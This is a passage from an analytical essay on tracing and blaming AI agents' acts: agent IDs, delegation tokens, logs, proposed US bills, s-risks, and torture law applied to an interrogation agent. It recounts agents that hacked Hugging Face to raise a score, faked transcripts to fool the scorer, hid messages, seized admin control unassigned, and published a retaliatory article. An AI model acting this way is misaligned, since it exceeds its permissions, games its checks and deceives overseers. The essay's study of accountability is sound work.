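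Even perfect evidence about whom people blame wouldn't settle whom they should blame. Participants blamed a human hacker more than an AI system that had made the same decision. A survey can't show whether they were right, perhaps because a machine lacks something that blame requires, or whether they underestimated the machine. Some of the judgements are plainly unreliable. The third juror's extra 15 points can't reflect the victim's conduct, which didn't change between the first question and the second.

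Courts still have to plan for such judgements, because jurors will bring them to the trial. Nguyen and colleagues describe how American courts handle the same problem with employees. In a Pennsylvania case, the jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer, and the court held the employer responsible for the combined 64%. If a court did the same with an AI agent, a juror could put 15% of the fault on the dental agent, and that share would fall on the practice rather than on Mrs Lund. Whether the practice ought to carry it depends on the arguments about control, knowledge and who profits from the agent, which a poll of jurors can't settle.

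## How can an agent's act be traced to a person?

Investigators can trace an agent's act to a person if the agent carried an identifier that leads to its owner, or if it left evidence that somebody recognises. Identifiers for agents are still at an early stage, so tracing depends mostly on evidence and the owner's cooperation. In July 2026 Hugging Face learned whose agents had attacked it because OpenAI was investigating something else.

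### From 16 to 21 July

When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it did not know which model had powered the agents. It thought they might be running on a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or an open-weight model with no restrictions. It reported the attack to law enforcement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data.

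On 19 July a security tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity by agents inside the company's systems. This activity was separate from the attack on Hugging Face, and at first nobody connected the two. OpenAI's staff then examined files from an account on an outside storage service, where the agents had been storing data. On 20 July they found Hugging Face login details among the files and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these logins after its attacker stole them. Its investigation had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

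OpenAI might have continued to see itself as a possible victim if the agents had not caused trouble inside the company on 19 July.

### If the owner had stayed silent

Without OpenAI's help, the most obvious evidence pointed to the wrong people. The agents had attacked from a hijacked machine rented by a customer of Modal, a cloud-computing company, and had logged in with other people's accounts. While fighting off the attack, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that machine and used them to reconstruct the attack, according to the company's timeline, which Schneier quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

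The server name might eventually have led Hugging Face to OpenAI, but it would not have proved that OpenAI's agents were responsible, since an outside hacker could have taken over the server. OpenAI held the transcripts that could settle the question. An American court could have ordered the company to produce them, but would have had much less power over a company abroad. Schneier thinks that if the model had come from a Chinese company, the result would have been "an international crisis".

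Outsiders might eventually have traced the agents to OpenAI. The agents had used a link-shortening website to store fragments of their code in almost a million web addresses, which stayed public for more than two months. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* describes how a group of researchers collected the addresses in September and reassembled over 80,000 pieces of code. Some of the code referred to an internal OpenAI service. Hugging Face had known that the agents used link shorteners, but it didn't know about these links.

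An owner may also fail to come forward because they don't know what their agent did. OpenAI has a security team and monitoring tools, and it still took about a week to connect its agent to what had happened. Someone running an agent on a rented server might never find out.

### Identifiers for agents

Suppose the dental practice lets patients' own AI agents manage their appointments online. On Thursday an agent that claims to act for Mrs Lund cancels her Friday appointment. She has never used an agent, so the practice needs to find out whose it was.

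*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an identifier for each instance of an AI system, roughly one chat session or one agent at work. The paper compares it to an aircraft's tail number, which lets investigators look up the history of a particular plane. Knowing only which model an agent runs on is like knowing only that the plane was a Boeing 747. The identifier would link to a description of the system, its past incidents, and any agents that created the instance or were created by it.

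The company that runs the agent would issue the identifier and attach it to the agent's requests, so the practice would have it on record. The customer's name would not have to be public. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, compare this to a licence plate, which anyone can read but which can be traced to the driver only through a registry.

Links between agents help with tracing when one agent starts others. *IDs for AI Systems* describes a scenario in which a scammer's agent creates several more through different AI companies, and the new agents telephone victims. The phone company records the agents' identifiers, and the police follow the links back to the first agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police could perhaps do the same by tracing internet addresses, so the identifiers may only save time.

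An attacker could forge an identifier or attach someone else's to their own agent, though digital signatures make both harder. Licence plates have the same weakness, since a bank robber can drive a stolen car. Leaving the identifier off an agent is easier, but a phone company or a bank could then refuse to serve it. Hugging Face could not have refused OpenAI's agents this way, because the agents broke in.

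### Signed permission

With a genuine identifier, the practice would know which agent had cancelled the appointment, but not whether Mrs Lund had authorised it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an agent should carry three digital documents, or "tokens". The first identifies the user and comes from an identity provider such as Google, much as when someone logs in to another website with a Google account. The second describes the agent. The third is a delegation token, signed by the user, which refers to the other two and states what the agent may do and when the permission expires. The practice's software would check the tokens before changing the calendar and reject an agent without Mrs Lund's signature.

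According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), agents now often act as if they were the user, and the service can't tell the difference. If the receptionist lets an agent use her password, the calendar will record the cancellation as hers. A delegation token names both her and the agent, which would protect her from blame for a choice she didn't make.

Companies have already built something similar for payments. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a Google protocol in which the user's authorisation is a signed mandate tied to a particular transaction, and mentions related protocols from Visa and from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe.

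A signature proves only what the user permitted, and the user may have permitted too much. South and colleagues think permissions written in ordinary language are too imprecise to enforce. They want software to translate the user's wishes into strict rules about which files and accounts the agent can reach, which the user then approves. They also warn that people who get too many approval requests start approving them without reading. The service also has to check for a signature, because a practice that could have done so and didn't would struggle to argue that it reasonably believed the agent was Mrs Lund's.

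In November 2025 the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged it too early to tell whether identifiers, signed permissions and the accompanying logs would work on a large scale.

### Logs and reasoning records

An activity log records what an agent did, such as the commands it ran and the messages it sent. The agent's operator may keep one, and so may each service the agent uses. But a log can identify an agent only if the agent has its own login. OpenAI gave many of its agents the same login for the shared software service where they built their message board, and stopped doing so for new runs only after the outage in early July.

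Agents can also tamper with logs. Wijk and colleagues found faked transcripts that showed a different command from the one the agent had run. *Swarm traces* also reports attempts to delete evidence from the internet. A log is therefore much better evidence if the agent can't edit it, or if someone else holds a copy. Hugging Face, for example, checked the logs it had recovered against its own platform's logs.

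Reasoning records preserve an agent's chain of thought. The company that runs the model usually holds them, so they do little to identify an unknown owner, but they can help explain the act once investigators know whom to ask. In Mrs Lund's case, they might show that another patient's agent had confused two people called Lund, or that its user had told it to free up a slot by pretending to be her.

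The agents at OpenAI that tried to fake their actions made little attempt to fake their reasoning, even though a scorer with full access would have seen the reasoning too. At least in that attack, the reasoning was probably the less corrupted record, but future agents may fake it as well.

Outside investigators depend on the company for access. OpenAI let Wijk and colleagues publish only thirty verbatim excerpts of reasoning, so they paraphrased others. They reported that they had flagged any redaction that mattered to their conclusions. METR now wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

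### Registers and the two bills

A register of providers lists the companies that supply agents. If the practice knows which company's agent cancelled the appointment, it can use the register to find out whom to contact, and the company can look up the customer. A register doesn't help if the agent's provider is unknown or never registered.

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, wants the Federal Trade Commission to keep such a register. He introduced his AI AGENT Act on 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI admitted that the agents were its own, but he had published a draft in June. The bill is mainly about competition. It would require large online platforms to accept the agents that consumers choose to shop or manage accounts for them. In return, the agents' providers would have to register and keep auditable records, and the commission could remove them from the register. Agents would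 also have to make clear to websites that they have valid authorisation (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *AI AGENT Act*). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, would identify or develop the technical standards for checking this.

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill does not cover an agent that controls the user's browser and acts as the user, the kind hardest to tell from a person. It also doesn't settle who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its authority. The bill was before the Senate Commerce Committee when the firm described it.

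Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act on 3 September. It would give NIST a year to write standards for organisations that use agents, covering tamper-proof logs and a continuous inventory of every agent they run. Gottheimer told Axios that companies should "know exactly who's behind" the agents on their networks (*New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*). The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, though the bill would push companies bidding for federal contracts to meet them. Axios noted that other AI bills had made little progress in this Congress.

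Warner's register would not have identified the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI was running them in an internal test. The other bill could have helped more, but only if OpenAI had adopted its standards. With a good inventory and logs that agents could not alter, the company could have compared its agents' activity with Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July instead of waiting for an unrelated alert.

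### Open-weight models and stolen accounts

When someone runs an agent on their own computer using an open-weight model, no AI company issues the identifier or keeps the logs. Chan and colleagues suggest a free, automated service that would issue identifiers to these agents, modelled on Let's Encrypt, which provides websites with security certificates. Honest users could then still use services that require identifiers. A criminal would not apply for one, so the police would have to rely on payment records, server rental records and seized computers.

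Restricting open-weight models to make tracing easier would also make some attacks harder to investigate. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the attack commands it needed to submit. It used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead.

Stolen accounts can make an innocent person look guilty. On 10 July one of OpenAI's agents found the login details of 14 Hugging Face accounts in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. An investigator who trusted the account names would have suspected the account holders. Chan and colleagues fear the same could happen with agent identifiers, and that the accused might lack the money or expertise to show that the system was wrong. They recommend that an identifier never be the only evidence.

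*Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes a biometric check on the owner before the owner's key signs a permission. With this check, a thief who had Mrs Lund's password could not sign a permission in her name. The thief could still copy a permission she had already signed, which is a reason to make permissions expire quickly or, as in *Provable Authority*, work only once.

### When hundreds of agents act together

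Once OpenAI had recognised one of the agents, the rest were easy to trace to a company because they were all OpenAI's. Deciding which agent was responsible for the break-in is much harder. One agent found working login details and later discovered how to make Hugging Face's servers leak data. Another was the first to run its own commands on those servers. Hundreds of others tested, copied and extended what those two had done. Before the attack, a coordinating agent had sent out hundreds of assignments for the wider effort to fool the scorer, and the recipients often passed parts of them on. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work that originated with the coordinator.

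If those agents had belonged to 700 different companies, identifiers linking each agent to its creator would not have exposed the coordinator, which gave the others work but hadn't created them. South and colleagues propose that an agent that delegates a task should also pass on the limits of its permission, and that the second agent should return a receipt for what it did. Investigators could follow the receipts, provided the agents used the system. But agents may communicate in other ways, as OpenAI's agents did when they wrote messages to one another in folder names.

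Agents can influence one another without sending messages. On 19 July, agents running on another of OpenAI's unreleased models found secret keys and code that earlier agents had left in a storage area. The later agents used these to regain administrator control of the shared software service, though nobody had assigned them this task. To trace an act like that, investigators need a record of what each agent read as well as what it sent.

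If the agents had different owners, even perfect records would produce a long list of people whose agents had each contributed to the harm, and dividing the cost among them would be a separate problem.

### The privacy objection

Identifiers that help police find a scammer can also help advertisers identify patients. Suppose Mrs Lund gets an agent, and it books her dentist, orders her medicine and looks for a divorce lawyer. If it shows the same identifier everywhere, the businesses could combine their records, much as advertisers use cookies to track people across websites. Chan and colleagues also worry that hackers could steal the database linking identifiers to names, that governments could demand it, and that services could turn people away because of a score attached to their agents. South and colleagues add that an identity provider such as Google could see every service an agent logs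 in to.

One answer is to give the agent a different pseudonym for each service, so that the dentist and the lawyer can't tell they have the same client. Another is to disclose only what the service needs, such as confirmation that a real person is behind the agent. A trusted intermediary could hold the person's name and release it only to authorised parties, for example for legal action. Chan and colleagues would also limit any requirement to high-stakes uses, such as large payments and contacting strangers.

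Some of these protections make tracing harder. OpenAI and Hugging Face solved their case by finding the same account in both companies' records, a comparison that separate pseudonyms would prevent. An intermediary offers the best compromise because it could still make the comparison under a court order. However, its database would be an obvious target for hackers and for governments that ignore the courts. That risk is easier to justify for an agent that moves large sums of money than for one that books dental appointments.

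## How does attribution affect the risk of AI-inflicted suffering?

Attribution affects this risk mainly through prevention. The precautions that could have stopped the suffering depend on whether a person ordered it, a designer built it in or an agent caused it on its own initiative, though the source makes little difference to someone in pain. Lawsuits offer less protection here than they do for Mrs Lund, because many possible victims could never sue.

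### What an s-risk is

An s-risk is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond any that has existed so far. *A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) sets the threshold at several orders of magnitude above all current suffering, or roughly a thousandfold or more. Even factory farming falls short of that, though Baumann uses it to show how an s-risk could come about. He divides s-risks into three classes.

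- **Incidental:** suffering is a by-product of an efficient way to get something else. Farmed animals live in miserable conditions because that is the cheapest way to produce meat, and nobody needs to want them to suffer.
- **Agential:** somebody wants to cause harm, whether out of sadism, hatred or revenge, or to carry out a threat.
- **Natural:** suffering happens without any powerful agent being involved, as it would if wild animals were starving on many planets.

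No agent causes natural s-risks, and Baumann finds them less worrying than the other kinds because there is no sign of life elsewhere. If humans took wild animals to other planets while making those planets habitable, he would class the result as an incidental s-risk.

All this is speculative. Baumann calls his examples informed guesses and warns that a vivid scenario can seem more likely than it is. Several of the examples also assume that artificial minds could suffer, and nobody knows whether they can. The agents of 2026 stole data and deleted files, which is far less severe than an s-risk.

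### Where the suffering comes from

Baumann classifies s-risks by how they arise and does not consider whether a human ordered the harmful act. Dividing his incidental and agential classes by the source of the act gives six cases.

| Class | Source of the act | Example | Preventive measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidental | Ordered by a human | A party tells an agent to simulate a billion voters in enough detail that they can feel, to find out how they would react to a war | Ethical review before anyone runs such simulations, as for animal experiments |
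| Incidental | Built in by a designer | A company trains its systems with pain-like signals because they learn faster that way | Rules on training methods, and research into painless ones |
| Incidental | Arising in the agent | An agent with the task of predicting a rival's next move decides by itself to simulate the rival's staff | Limits on the agent's computing power, and monitoring of how it uses it |
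| Agential | Ordered by a human | A dictator tells agents to torment digital copies of his opponents | Agents that refuse, and institutions that keep such people out of power |
| Agential | Built in by a designer | An army builds an agent that will torture captives if the enemy does not surrender | A treaty against such systems, with inspections |
| Agential | Arising in the agent | An agent that trained by fighting other agents has become vengeful | Training that never rewards cruelty, and tests for spite before release |

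In the three incidental cases, a data centre that refused to run simulations that can feel without a permit could stop the party, the company and the agent alike. A painless substitute might also work, because nobody in these cases wants the suffering. If a simulation without feelings predicted voters just as well, the party would have no reason to use one with feelings. The substitute would have to be cheap, though. Baumann notes that people may prefer a painless method in principle but be unwilling to pay for it.

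A painless substitute is no use to a dictator who wants his opponents to suffer. Preventing agential suffering means dealing with whoever or whatever wants it, which requires knowing where the wish came from. Removing the dictator would not help if his AI agents had become vengeful in training, and retraining them would not help if he could still order the torment.

Little in the 2026 incidents suggests that an agent wanted to hurt someone. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were pursuing a score, and the harm was a side effect. The closest case is probably the article that the agent MJ Rathbun published about a programmer who had rejected its code. The article looks like a small act of revenge, but the agent's operator had given it a combative personality, so it is unclear how much of the hostility came from the agent itself.

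### Misuse or misalignment?

People who work on AI safety call it misuse when a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm, and misalignment when the system pursues something its designers and users did not want. A company that thinks it has a misuse problem can screen its customers, train its agents to refuse certain requests and report offenders to the police. If it thinks the problem is misalignment, it will change the training, test more and monitor the agents more closely. The wrong diagnosis can therefore waste effort, because banning a customer doesn't fix an agent that would have done the same for anyone.

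An agent that follows every instruction will not start tormenting people on its own initiative, but it will do so if the dictator orders it to. Some human guards might refuse such orders, but language models in the delegation experiments refused dishonest requests much less often than people did. An agent that judged orders for itself might refuse the dictator, but it might also refuse a legitimate order to shut down.

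This trade-off appears in a debate about rape in war. Some experts have told the United Nations that robots, unlike human soldiers, do not rape, and a UN special rapporteur has formally acknowledged the point. Homayounnejad and Overill answer that armies could program future humanoid robots to rape and torture, and that some political and military leaders have believed the ends justified such means. If they are right, robots would eliminate the cruelty of individual soldiers but not the cruelty that their leaders want. Homayounnejad and Overill also discuss a prototype robot that rejects human instructions unless certain conditions hold. Its designers wrote those conditions by hand, so this kind of safeguard depends on the designers not wanting the cruelty themselves.

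Misuse and misalignment are harder to distinguish when a person sets a goal and lets the agent choose how to reach it. For example, a prison governor tells an agent to halve the number of fights, and the agent locks every prisoner in solitary confinement. This is close to misuse if he guessed that it would, but misalignment if he is horrified. The classification can also change over time. If a dictator trains his agents to be cruel and then dies, what began as misuse continues with nobody giving orders.

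AI agents could also cause suffering through their operators' indifference, which is neither misuse nor misalignment. For example, a company's product might depend on simulated minds that suffer, and its managers might know this and not mind. They did not set out to hurt anyone, and their agents are doing what the company wants. Neither screening customers nor making the agents more faithful to the company's wishes would prevent the suffering. Factory farming works in much the same way, so preventing misuse and misalignment may not prevent every s-risk.

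### An interrogation agent and the law on torture

No court has ever dealt with an s-risk, but courts do deal with torture, and its legal definition turns on who intended the suffering. The United Nations' *Convention against Torture* defines torture as an act that meets four conditions:

1. It causes severe physical or mental pain or suffering.
2. The suffering is "intentionally inflicted".
3. It serves a purpose such as obtaining information, punishing, intimidating or discriminating.
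4. A public official, or someone acting in an official capacity, inflicts it, instigates it, consents to it or acquiesces in it.

Pain that arises only from lawful punishment does not count.

A police force leases an agent to question detainees. The agent decides what to ask and when, and controls the light and heating in the cells. Its designer rewarded it in training for obtaining answers that turned out to be accurate. Nobody has told it to hurt anyone, but it finds that exhausted people talk, and it keeps one detainee awake for five nights.

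Parts of automated interrogation already exist. In 1983 the CIA tested Analiza, a simple program that questioned a man, remembered his answers and probed for his weak points. The CIA's report remarked that he was lucky to have an off switch, which he would not have had in a real interrogation overseas. *Stranger Than Science Fiction* (McAllister, 2017), a student's article in the *Minnesota Law Review*, describes this test and an automated kiosk that questions travellers at borders and monitors their eyes, voice and posture for signs of lying. *Coercion without contact* (Perez-Sales) lists systems, some in use and some only proposed, that recommend interrogation schedules and question sequences to put as much psychological pressure as possible on a detainee.

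*Constructing Electronic Liability for International Crimes* (2023) infers from the use of robots in interrogation that they can inflict torture. This inference is weak for a machine that only asks questions, but plausible for one that controls the prisoner's cell. Such an agent could also cause suffering without any cruel tendency. According to a 2016 scientific review that Perez-Sales cites, no available technology reliably tells truth from lies in realistic conditions. An agent that mistook honest answers for lies would have a reason to keep pressuring a prisoner who had nothing more to tell.

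Five nights without sleep very probably cause severe suffering, and the agent was after information. That leaves intention and the official's involvement.

### Whose intention?

The Convention does not specify who must intend the suffering. If an AI agent can form intentions, its own intention might be enough to meet the requirement. McAllister sets out two philosophers' views on whether a machine can do this. John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook for handling Chinese symbols. The man can answer questions in Chinese correctly by following the rules, but he understands none of it, and Searle thinks the same is true of a computer. Daniel Dennett points to Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its designers did not find the winning moves, and Dennett thinks the best way to explain them is by what Deep Blue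 was trying to do. McAllister thinks the question is too unsettled to leave to courts after a prisoner has been hurt.

She fears that a machine will commit the act while nobody has the guilty mind that the crime requires. Officials could then escape responsibility by calling the machine "rogue" or "malfunctioning". This sort of evasion has a precedent. When the United States joined the Convention against Torture in 1994, it declared that torture requires a specific intent to cause severe suffering. In 2002, government lawyers used that declaration to argue that an interrogator who knew he would cause severe pain was not torturing anyone if his precise objective was something else, such as getting information. On that reading, an engineer who only wanted accurate answers could hardly be guilty, even if he knew that the agent caused severe pain to get them.

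The Committee Against Torture, which monitors the Convention, reads it differently. Its *General Comment No. 2* (2007) determines intent and purpose objectively from the circumstances rather than by asking about the perpetrators' motives. Bagchi, in *Intention, Torture, and the Concept of State Crime*, argues similarly that a state's intention depends on the apparent reasons for what it did, not on what particular officials intended. This approach still requires an intention, but it lets a court infer one. If a ministry runs the agent in forty police stations, and prisoners in all of them go without sleep until they confess, the ministry can't plausibly claim that it intended only to question them.

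### From the first night to the fifth

Perez-Sales suggests asking whether the suffering was incidental, tolerated or deliberately produced, and the answer for the police station could change within a week.

For the first two nights, no human knows what the agent is doing. The police don't intend the suffering, so unless a court decides that software can have intentions, this is probably not torture. It can still be unlawful, because the Convention also forbids cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment. The Committee Against Torture notes that a victim of such treatment may not have to prove it had a forbidden purpose. States are responsible for private contractors who act on their behalf, so they can hardly escape responsibility for a machine they run themselves. The legal scholar Boutin says that debates about military AI have paid relatively little attention to state responsibility, but it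 may be the most useful kind for this prisoner.

On the third morning a guard finds the prisoner shaking and confused and tells the captain, who leaves the agent running. The Committee holds that officials acquiesce in torture if they know or have reasonable grounds to believe it is happening and fail to take proper steps to stop it. It developed this rule for abuse by private people, such as domestic violence, where the torturer had a mind. Here the captain may be acquiescing in something that no one intends. A prosecutor would do better to rely on what the captain does. He knows that the agent will keep the prisoner awake and he could switch it off, but he leaves it on because he wants the answers, so from then on the intention is his.

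If the police later order more copies because confessions have doubled, the suffering is deliberately produced, and calling the agent rogue would be absurd.

The Committee holds that senior officials who did not know about torture can still be criminally responsible if they should have known it was likely and took no reasonable steps to prevent it. An official who puts an untested agent in charge of a prisoner's sleep and never reads the logs would struggle to show that they had taken reasonable steps. *Outsourcing humanity* (2025), by the International Committee of the Red Cross, stresses that people in detention depend on their captors for everything. A prisoner therefore cannot be expected to report the harm.

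### Is programming instigation?

Instigating or ordering an act means getting somebody else to do it, so programming a machine is a poor example of either. This doesn't excuse the programmer. A police engineer who writes a rule that chills the cell whenever a prisoner refuses to answer inflicts the suffering, using the agent as a tool. *War Torts* likewise treats it as an easy case for prosecution when someone intentionally programs an autonomous weapon to commit a serious violation of the law of war.

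A minister who asks a software company for such a rule instigates its engineers, who are people and could refuse. The engineers could not use the minister's request as a defence, since the Convention does not accept a superior's order as a justification for torture. They might argue instead that they are not public officials, but the Committee would probably answer that contractors who carry out a state's work act in an official capacity. In a war, their status would not matter, because torture as a war crime does not require a state agent, according to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Torture, inhuman and degrading treatment*.

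The leased agent is a harder case, because its designer rewarded accurate answers and never thought about sleep. McAllister argues that recklessness can be enough for torture. She relies on a German case about Nazi officials who helped parade a socialist senator and a Jewish man through a small town in 1933, making them wear humiliating signs. The court found it sufficient that the officials must have thought it possible that they were contributing to a system of violence. But that case is decades older than the Convention, and the American declaration would exclude recklessness. A designer who never considered the risk is less culpable than a reckless one, so under most readings he has not committed torture, though he may have been negligent.

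### McAllister's protocol

McAllister wants states to add a protocol to the Convention against Torture that would judge torture by machine by conduct rather than intention. It would declare that using robots in interrogation may foreseeably lead to abuse and that the humans behind them are liable as indirect perpetrators. It would also cover threats, because a prisoner alone with a machine may come to see the human outside as the only source of mercy. States would have to meet again to revise the protocol as the technology changed.

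She answers the objection that the Convention is already adequate by pointing out that it did not stop the CIA from torturing people after 2001. That is true, but a government whose lawyers could get around the Convention could also get around a protocol, or decline to sign it. Perez-Sales describes a group of scholars who think existing human rights law can deal with new technology if courts and treaty bodies interpret it more precisely, and they seem to be right about most of the week at the police station. The captain, the ministry and the superior who never looked would all be responsible under the Committee's standards.

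They would not make anyone guilty of torture for the first two nights. Dropping the requirement of intention would close that gap, but it would also make an engineer a torturer for an honest fault in their software, which would greatly weaken the word. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime's *Convention against Torture* notes that the treaty leaves room for broader definitions in national law, so a country could instead create a lesser offence of leaving a detainee under the control of an unsupervised machine. The Committee already mentions recording all interrogations as a way to prevent torture. If somebody also had to watch the recordings every day, the prisoner would lose one night's sleep instead of five.

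### Victims who cannot sue

Mrs Lund can use the law because she is a person who can sue, the practice can pay, and the court will enforce its judgment. The prisoner is in a weaker position because the state that hurt him also runs the courts. The victims of an s-risk could be unable to sue at all, with no defendant able to pay and no court to enforce a judgment.

If an AI agent manages a shed of 100,000 hens and a fault kills them, the farmer can sue the designer for the price of the birds. But the agent might instead save money by letting the air get so foul that it burns the hens' eyes. If they keep laying, the farmer has lost nothing and may be pleased with the savings. The hens can't sue, and nobody else has suffered a loss that a court would compensate. Liability therefore gives the designer a reason to keep the hens alive, but not to prevent this kind of suffering.

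Digital minds, if they are possible, would be worse off than hens, because an inspector can at least see a hen. A voter simulated for an election forecast might exist for an hour on a company's server and leave no trace except the forecast. The law would treat it as the company's property, so the company would be both the wrongdoer and the only party with a right to complain. Salib and Goldstein propose letting advanced AI systems sue, but their aim is to keep humans safe, and their proposal suits systems that can bargain and plan. A mind created to be confused and frightened could not hire a lawyer, though a public guardian could act for it if the guardian knew it existed.

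The largest harms would also exceed any company's assets. Weil's proposal to charge companies extra damages for near misses is meant for such cases, but it requires a smaller accident first, with a victim who sues. If the first victims are hens or simulations, there may be no lawsuit in which to award those damages. Courts also cannot deter a dictator who already controls them or an agent that has made them powerless.

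Criminal law and regulation avoid part of this difficulty because the victim does not have to start the case. A prosecutor can charge someone with cruelty to a dog without the dog's help. But cruelty laws often exempt standard farming practices, so the animals kept in the largest numbers get the least protection. The same could happen to digital minds if an industry came to depend on them before anyone wrote the rules, which is a good reason to decide early who must check a system for signs of suffering and who may switch it off. Giving a named person a duty in advance is more useful against an s-risk than attributing responsibility afterwards.

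### Does it matter whether anyone meant it?

One view is that only the expected amount of suffering matters, meaning its probability multiplied by its size. Pain is just as bad for the mind that feels it when it is a by-product as when it is intended. On this view, people who try to prevent s-risks should ignore who would be to blame and work on whatever reduces expected suffering the most.

The other view gives special weight to deliberate cruelty because suffering is its goal. An indifferent company running a simulation to make a forecast creates only as much suffering as it has a use for, and turns the simulation off afterwards to save electricity. A sadist with the same computers would leave it running, look for ways to make the suffering worse, block any attempt at rescue and use any extra resources to create more suffering.

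These views conflict less than they appear to, because the second is largely a claim about the size of the disaster, which the first can take into account. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 1 in 100 chance of a disaster that arises as a by-product and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a deliberate one. If the deliberate disaster would be a thousand times as large, it accounts for ten times as much expected suffering. If it would be only ten times as large, the by-product disaster accounts for ten times as much. Nobody knows the real figures. Baumann hopes that sadism will be rare among future agents, and society punishes it, whereas the pressure to produce things cheaply acts on every company at once and society rewards cheap production.

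In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) argue for focusing on cruel people. Dictators with strongly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits were involved in some of the greatest catastrophes in history. Althaus and Baumann argue that such people could cause s-risks if they gained access to advanced technology such as whole brain emulation, which would run a detailed copy of a person's brain on a computer. EA Forum's *Risks from malevolent actors* summarises two of their proposals, which are to choose people who score low on malevolence to be copied this way and to reduce malevolent traits in the environments where AI systems train.

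Whether cruelty would come from a human or a machine matters even to someone who cares only about the amount of suffering, because the two sources need different precautions. One of the two proposals would keep cruel people from becoming software, while the other would prevent AI agents from developing cruelty themselves. History gives much more reason to worry about humans, since there have been many cruel rulers but no known case of an AI agent that wanted people to suffer for its own satisfaction. But rulers have always needed thousands of people to carry out their cruelty, and some of those people refused, deserted or warned the victims. Obedient agents would remove that obstacle, so a cruel human with such agents seems more dangerous than either alone.

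Threats are hard to classify by motive. Baumann counts them as agential because someone intends to cause suffering if the other side does not give in. Yet whoever makes the threat may take no pleasure in suffering and hope never to carry it out. An AI agent could learn to make such threats simply because they work in negotiations. Screening the agent for sadism would not detect this, so its designers would have to test how it bargains.

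### Does blaming the agent let its makers relax?

If people blame the agent for harm, its makers may feel less pressure to prevent the next case. McAllister worries about the word "rogue" for this reason, and she thinks a robot that goes too far in an interrogation may be a symptom of human complicity. The experiments on blame suggest that the public does not excuse companies so easily, and courts have mostly rejected the argument that the agent was responsible. But in all those cases somebody had complained. Where the victims are animals or simulations, a company may have only its reputation to lose, and a plausible story about a rogue agent could be enough to protect that reputation.

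Refusing ever to blame the agent is also risky. If everyone assumes that a human must have ordered the cruelty, investigators will look for a culprit among the users and leave the model and all its copies unchanged. Engineers need to know when the agent chose to be cruel, but that choice doesn't excuse the company. A company that blames its agent should therefore have to show what it has changed in the agent's training, and until it does, regulators could keep the agent away from anyone it might hurt.

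### Punishing an agent that can suffer

*Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, published in The Gradient, argues that punishing military robots is not totally absurd, although most theorists think it is. But if punishment requires suffering, as Sparrow holds, successfully punishing a robot would add to the suffering that people concerned about s-risks want to prevent.

Punishing software could add a great deal of suffering. If the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face had been able to suffer, and a court had sentenced each to a year of it, they would have suffered for about 700 years in total as punishment for stealing some code and causing a good deal of disruption. Software is easy to copy, so an angry government or a vengeful individual could inflict far more. Baumann lists retribution among the causes of agential s-risks and gives the extraordinary cruelty of some human penal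 systems as an example. In the worst case, public demand for punishing machines could itself bring about an s-risk.

Retraining the agent would usually give the same protection as punishing it, which weakens the argument that a little suffering now may deter a great deal later.

Retraining an agent could hurt it as much as punishing it would if the agent suffers from negative rewards. Baumann notes that sufficiently advanced systems might, and that evolution's use of pain suggests such rewards could make learning more efficient. A court that ordered retraining could at least require the designer to use the mildest effective method, as many countries already require of scientists who experiment on animals.
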